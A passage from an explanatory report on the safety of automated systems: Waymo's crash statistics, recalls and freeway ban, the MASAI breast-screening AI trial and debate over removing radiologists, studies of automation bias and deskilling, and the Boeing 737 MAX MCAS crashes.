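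Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of those cars, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would wrongly make it look twice as dangerous.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. A federal estimate says 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury and airbag figures are not corrected this way, so they probably understate how often people crash.

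Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault and records the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the taxi. A taxi with no driver, and often no passenger, has fewer people in it to injure, which could make it look safer than it is. But a Waymo's airbags inflate in a crash even when it is empty, and crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as crashes that caused injuries. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%.

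The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars. Newer cars have better safety features, so some of Waymo's advantage might come from the vehicle. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars explained very little of the advantage, since Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90% lower than those for the newer cars and 92% lower than those for cars of every age.

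The comparison still has limits. The human mileage data do not show the time of day, which matters because crashes are more frequent late at night, and none of the cities compared gets much snow. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records leave out such vehicles for human drivers too. This treats both sides alike but can miss harm caused by a car that stops in the wrong place.

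On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes this crash in a review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When a Waymo contributed to a crash, it was usually by being too cautious.

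### The insurers' study

Waymo chose the method behind its own figures, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published one in July 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers the reports that Waymo and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024.

Those reports include incidents that no human driver would mention to the police, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted crashes in which an airbag had inflated, but not those in which someone had complained of pain but left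 the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard. Waymo cars were in 89 of these, and in 64 of those cases the Waymo had no human driver.

Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, and single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 200 crashes, so the researchers' filter could explain the whole difference only if it wrongly discarded about 136 driverless Waymo crashes.

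The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in the city, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. This may differ from the 35% figure partly because IIHS counted all crashes that people would report, including those without injuries, and because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where it drives most.

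IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports sceptics' concern that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Federal law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and failing to report crashes is risky for their business.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and its competitors publish nothing comparable. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, which has since lost its permits to run driverless cars in California, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. Nobody can calculate crash rates from those counts without mileage. California does record test driving, which totaled just over 9 million miles for all permit holders in the year to November 2025, less than half of them driverless, according to a California State Assembly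 paper. That is too little driving to draw many conclusions about serious injuries. The state's 2026 rules require broader data reporting, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, so comparisons may become easier.

Waymo's results are probably better than those of a typical driverless car, because a company with a bad record has less reason to volunteer its mileage. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

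### Why deaths are harder to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles reveal little about them. If deaths occur at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). An analyst can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after n miles without a death,

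highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The same rule works for any rare event, including serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles. Waymo had none there in 67 million miles, so its highest plausible rate is 3 ÷ 67, or about 0.045 per million miles, which is less than a third of the human benchmark of 0.15.

The required distances are much longer for deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles if the rate were close to the human one.

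Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving them, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three. One was a multi-vehicle collision at a San Francisco intersection in January 2025, which killed one person. In another, in Arizona later that year, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died after landing in the road. The Waymos in those two crashes were empty and were hit from behind, one while stopped in traffic and the other as it slowed to turn into a parking lot, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026).

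The third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026. According to the preliminary police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, a man entered the road, an SUV hit him, and he fell into the opposite lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo says the man struck the left rear of its car, which had detected him and slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

It would be misleading to ignore these crashes because Waymo was not to blame. The human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. Each fatal crash increases the distance a fleet must drive before anyone can reject a death rate as high as the human average:

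| Fatal crashes so far | Highest plausible rate | Miles needed to reject 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 580 million |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 710 million |

Two of the three crashes happened before the end of June 2026. Average American drivers would have caused about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by then, and by chance would have caused two or fewer about 43% of the time. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with either a large reduction in deaths or none. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate counts deaths per mile and includes rural roads and freeways, whereas the Waymo figure counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small.

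Serious injuries are an imperfect substitute for deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious, so the two fatal crashes are presumably among its three serious ones. If so, the 95% reduction is mostly a drop in injuries that people survived, and deaths may have fallen by much less.

Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but simulating past human crashes cannot reveal new kinds that only software would cause.

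### Faults that every car shares

Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so they are prone to making the same mistakes, like the hospitals that shared one system. When a human driver misreads a construction sign, other drivers do not automatically misread it too.

A software release of 20 August 2025 introduced one such fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the feature could make a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on to get out of the bus's way while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

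A software correction can reach as many cars as the fault did. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Retraining that many human drivers would take longer. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

But the violations continued after the update. On 1 December, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute while students were boarding. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) quotes the school district's police chief, who said Waymo had refused repeated requests to stop operating. Waymo replied that its cars now performed better around school buses than human drivers. Stopping would have cost the company its fares in the city, and the children endangered by its decision to continue were not its customers.

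NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026 because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's response that it had received no citations since March.

Waymo, which began offering freeway rides in November 2025, also had trouble with closed lanes. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated them all by 29 June.

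The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department pointed out that the latest incidents had followed Waymo's corrective measures (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). It will lift the ban only when the company demonstrates an effective solution.

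Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and announced two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a repair at the end of November. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal but something then blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo had already completed its update for hand-directed traffic on 6 November.

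None of the eleven autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury, but eleven is a small sample. Even if each incident had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5% chance that none of them did. California acted before anyone was hurt, much as aviation regulators have held back a proposal to save money by flying airliners with one pilot. The 95% reduction in serious crashes covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure this danger.

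Software repairs have also fallen short on flooded roads. NHTSA (2026) recorded that by 20 April 2026, every affected car had an interim update that restricted driving in bad weather. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. An update can reach a whole fleet within days, but it may not fix the problem. Testing it for rare situations also takes much longer than installing it.

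A shared fault could cancel the benefits so far by causing crashes in only a small share of cars. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had avoided about 55 serious-injury crashes. If a faulty update led one car in eighty to cause such a crash, the fleet of 4,488 would have about 55 more. Nothing close to this has happened. Waymo installs updates in stages, so it can stop a bad release before it reaches every car. It also owns the whole fleet and can take it off the road. But staged release works best for faults that show up quickly. The first known school-bus incident came on 22 September, about a week after Waymo had deployed the faulty release widely.

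### Is slightly safer enough?

Waymo reduces injuries so much that its use on surface streets does not depend on how much safer than human drivers a car must be. That requirement could decide whether a less capable competitor may operate. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They found that early release generally saved more lives, in some scenarios hundreds of thousands over several decades.

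Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose driverless cars replace human driving that would cause 8,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 800 lives a year, so a country that waits ten years for cars that are 90% safer misses the chance to save 8,000 lives. After that it saves 7,200 lives a year, but so would a country that started early, provided its cars had improved as fast. They might even improve faster, since companies learn from driving on real roads.

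Early release could also delay the much safer cars if the early ones caused a scandal. If that delay lasted more than 15 months while the early cars stayed on the road, it would cause more deaths than the 8,000 prevented by early release. The likelihood of such a delay depends on how the public reacts. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, argued that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard than people before they are widely used (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025).

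This proposal would also be difficult to apply, because a regulator could not tell from deaths alone that a car was 10% safer. In RAND's earlier study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles, and their method gives about 50 billion for 10%. A regulator would have to rely on injuries, which are much more common, and assume that deaths fell in proportion. A rare fault shared by the whole fleet could make that assumption false. A small measured advantage might also come from the choice of benchmark, since correcting for unreported crashes alone changed Waymo's injury result by eight percentage points.

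Cheaper rides could also cancel a small safety advantage by increasing traffic. If driverless cars are 10% safer per mile, total harm rises once people travel more than 11% further than they would have driven themselves. With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, they would have to travel more than five times as far.

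## AI readers in breast cancer screening

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden ran a randomised trial, called MASAI, of AI for reading mammograms, the breast X-rays used to look for cancer in women without symptoms. Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those working as usual. Because chance decided which cases were read with AI, the researchers could measure the human baseline directly, whereas Waymo has to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed in its place.

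### The MASAI trial

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Double reading catches cancers that one reader would miss, but it doubles the work in an understaffed speciality, and nearly all the scans are normal.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Because at least one radiologist looked at every scan, the program never cleared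 a woman by itself.

| | Double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a woman's normal screening result but before her next screening, or within two years if she isn't due another. Some are tumours the readers missed, and others grew after the scan. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. With AI it was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result.

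The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, because readers who find more cancers of one kind could still be missing more of another. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a test of *non-inferiority*, which checks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, here 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit, 1.18, was below 1.20.

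Passing does not mean that AI reduced interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 41% of the time. The result is also compatible with an 18% increase, or about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The phrase "Fewer missed cancer cases" in the title of Lund University's announcement therefore overstates the interval cancer result. The increase in cancers found at screening is better established, with a confidence interval of 9% to 51%.

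Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Unless this gap is due to chance, most of the additional cancers would have stayed hidden for more than two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may help. Others might never have made the woman ill. Doctors call finding these cancers overdiagnosis, and treating them does only harm. Overdiagnosis also raises the measured sensitivity, because each of these cancers counts as correctly detected.

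The additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is some evidence against overdiagnosis, which is more common with tumours that have not invaded the surrounding tissue. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

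Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, lists further limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It also did not assess cost-effectiveness. The 44% is a reduction in readings, so to work out its financial savings, a hospital would have to subtract the cost of the software and any additional follow-up tests from the money saved on readings.

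Even so, the buyer's and the patient's interests coincide in MASAI. In the adoption condition, b is probably positive and the added harm h is probably negative, so a hospital can gain from the software without making anyone else worse off. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use the software. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says they mostly just need to connect it to their existing computer systems.

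### Removing the only radiologist

American hospitals generally have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they can't save money by replacing a second reader. To cut reading costs much further, they would have to leave some scans unread by any radiologist.

In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the United States, proposed letting AI read mammograms first and having radiologists check only the abnormal ones. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he saw "major savings" in this approach. Radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown. Katz said hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" at once if regulations allowed it, and he asked other hospital executives whether they should push New York State to change its rules. Sandra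 Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, called the idea a "game-changer". David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, said that when its AI reads a scan as negative in a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death", and that hospitals would gladly cut costs at patients' expense if the law let them. The Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in Katz's hospitals, said that technology should strengthen doctors' judgment, not replace it. Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both sides have interests at stake, since radiologists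 have jobs to protect and executives have budgets to manage. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted in 2016 that radiologists would be replaced. Their number in the United States has grown since, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

MASAI supports using AI to drop the second reader for most scans in a double-reading programme, but it provides no direct evidence for dropping the remaining human reader. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* quotes Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, as saying it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

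The study of software versions gives an idea of how much the remaining radiologist contributed. The version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of past mammograms on which radiologists had found cancer. About one in eight scored 9 or less, and under MASAI's rule a single radiologist would have had to find those cancers. A hospital that kept the rule but removed that radiologist would have missed them all. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which would cut the number missed by about half.

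A hospital could lose fewer cancers by letting the AI clear only scans with lower scores. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculated the effect on 99,489 women in Norway's screening programme, in whom radiologists had found 688 cancers:

| Scans that no radiologist reads | Reduction in reading | Cancers among the unread scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) |
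| Scores 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) |
| Scores 1 to 7, or 1 to 9 in dense breasts | 77.0% | 33 (4.8%) |

The second row closely matches Lubarsky's figure, since 21 cancers among 70,447 unread scans is about 3 per 10,000 scans. That rate sounds negligible only because cancer is rare. A program that called all 99,489 scans normal would have missed just 69 radiologist-detected cancers per 10,000.

But this calculation counts only the cancers that would be missed if radiologists were removed. AI can also help radiologists find cancers they would have missed. Both versions of the MASAI software gave the top score to about 45% of the scans that preceded an interval cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and followed the women for 39 months.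 The program caught 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%).

A prospective Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a procedure very close to Katz's. The AI cleared the low-risk scans, about two thirds of the total, and radiologists read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the programme found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. This is good evidence against Suhail's prediction if he meant that such a programme would find fewer cancers overall. Some women would still be harmed because the AI would clear a cancer that a radiologist would have seen. The detection rate can rise despite such misses, so a fair test of Katz's plan would also have to count interval cancers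 among the women whose scans nobody read.

Results from one screening programme may not carry over to another. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone, covering 1.2 million examinations. They found an average AUC of 0.89, meaning an 89% chance that the AI gives a randomly chosen scan with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. They estimated that the AUC in a new programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. They concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist, and that each programme should first test a system on its own patients.

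When Google's researchers tried their program on current scans at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the cutoff between normal and suspicious needed resetting. If a change like that happened in a programme where the AI cleared scans alone, every hospital using the same software could start missing cancers at the same time, and the interval cancers that revealed the problem might take up to two years to appear. A radiologist who reads every scan might notice much sooner.

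In 2026 the German company Vara obtained a certification that lets its software clear some mammograms without a radiologist and refer the rest to one, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*. The evidence included a study of 461,818 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 with double reading. That study was not randomised, and it tested AI supporting radiologists rather than working alone. In a trial of 900 people, a program that checks for an eye disease caused by diabetes without a specialist met the targets agreed with the American medical regulator.

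### Who would gain from the savings

To compare Katz's savings with the harm, suppose a radiologist's reading costs $30, a made-up price. If radiologists skip 10,000 low-risk scans, the hospital saves $300,000 but, at the Norwegian rate, misses three cancers they would have found. The hospital saves $100,000 for each missed cancer.

If a delayed diagnosis does more than $100,000 of harm and the AI finds no additional cancers, patients lose more than the hospital gains. The hospital would still save money if it paid less than $100,000 in damages per missed cancer. If the AI also leads radiologists to additional cancers, as in Spain, patients as a group may benefit too. A hospital could therefore save about the same amount whether its service became safer or more dangerous. It is also unclear how much hospitals would pay in damages. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body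 that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has only recently received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

Suhail also claims that hospitals would gladly cut costs at patients' expense if the law let them. A case from outside radiology bears on this. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic before anyone had evaluated it independently. The program warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not recognised how poorly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. The case shows that hospitals will adopt an unproven system, but not that they did so to save money.

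### Radiologists who trust a wrong answer

Keeping a radiologist is a safeguard only if the radiologist notices the AI's mistakes. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested this by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

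Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is a large *automation bias*, which long experience only partly reduced.

Sánchez cautions that these figures do not predict performance in a clinic, because the readings had no consequences for patients and the advice was wrong far more often than a real system's would be. If very experienced readers always reacted to advice as they did in the experiment, they would rate 71% of mammograms correctly when 30% of the advice was wrong, but 82% when 1% was wrong.

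That helps explain how automation bias can be real while MASAI's results are good. The trial measured radiologists and software together, so its results already account for any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI gave them a low score. Even with any such misses, radiologists found more cancers with the AI than without it.

A later experiment looked at cancers that the AI fails to mark, which is the error that matters most when a single radiologist reads the low-scoring scans. Ten NHS readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were few readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

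Training does not reliably solve the problem either. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. Those whose model had been altered to give wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those with an unaltered model. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

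The problem may have more to do with receiving advice than with using AI. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, the doctors' accuracy suffered about equally. Double reading avoids this if the second radiologist gives an opinion before seeing the first one's, and radiologists could do the same with an AI reader. The hospital would then lose the benefit of AI marks that draw a radiologist's eye to a tumour. Employers also face the cost, described earlier, of keeping reviewers attentive as errors become rarer.

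### Do doctors lose their skills?

Doctors who rely on AI might also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. In another, of 1,058 patients, they found one in 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it.

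In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, especially if doctors tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk. Sánchez found no other study that measured skill loss directly, and this one cannot show whether any loss lasts.

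Even if the whole drop was a loss of skill, doctors who nearly always have the AI would still find more adenomas than before. The AI adds 9 to 14 percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, going by the two trials, and the loss of skill would take away 6 points when it is off. The loss would cancel the gain only if the AI was off in 60% to 70% of examinations, which could happen in a centre with only a few AI machines. For a centre that uses AI every day, the greater danger is an outage like the one CrowdStrike caused, which would leave many hospitals relying on weakened skills at the same time.

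### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

A doctor working with an AI may do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to beat both partners when the person was the stronger one, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They did worse at choosing between given options, as most diagnoses require, than at tasks such as writing.

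A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine. Fifty doctors diagnosed patients from written cases, some with ordinary reference sources and some with the language model GPT-4 as well. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test why they gained so little. GPT-4 is several generations old, and doctors could lose even more accuracy by overruling a stronger model.

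These results weaken the case for keeping a person in every decision, since a radiologist can overrule the AI when it is right as well as when it is wrong. Human-AI teams seem better suited to breast screening than to diagnosis from written cases, because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much of the work of making one. MASAI had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show how many cancers its radiologists caught despite a low AI score, or how many they dismissed after the AI had marked them.

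## Airliners: the Boeing 737 MAX and the proposal for a single pilot

Airliners already combine human pilots with automation, and they are extremely safe. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. In 2025 airlines made nearly 40 million flights and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. FlightGlobal (2023) quotes a Boeing executive as saying accident rates had fallen by 45% in twenty years, and fatal accidents by nearly 80%.

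Automation is probably part of the reason flying has become safer. Since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, many new airliners have had flight envelope protection, software that stops pilots from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, for example by flying too slowly to stay in the air. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that these aircraft have a 91% lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control than the previous generation. By the end of 2025, they had made more than 293 million flights and gone ten years without a fatal accident of this kind.

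Airbus sells these aircraft, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. The older generation did more of its flying in decades when training, weather forecasts and air traffic control were worse. Fatal accidents of all kinds fell by nearly 80% in twenty years, so general improvements could account for much of the 91%. Software and two pilots also flew these aircraft together, so the record cannot show how safe either would be alone.

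### How MCAS caused two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that followed fixed rules and was not AI. Congressional investigators studied the aircraft for 18 months and published their findings in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

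MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift. When a sensor's reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. If the reading stayed high, it did so again. The MAX had two sensors but MCAS used only one, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly during a normal climb.

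The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

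Lion Air flight 610 took off on 29 October 2018 with the same aircraft and a new crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 people.

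Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed. Most of them first learned of it from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November 2018, twelve days after the first crash. Yet the aircraft's safety depended on pilots noticing a malfunction and stopping it. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that the company had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

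An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed also did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

After that crash, Boeing and the FAA put much of the blame on the pilots. They had some grounds, because the crew on the previous day had managed to stop MCAS. But both captains who died had more than 5,000 hours of experience on 737s. Of the three flights on which MCAS responded to a faulty sensor, two crashed and the other landed only with an extra pilot's help. The crashes count as harm from automation, because the previous 737 model had no MCAS to push its nose down when a sensor failed.

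### The cost of simulator training

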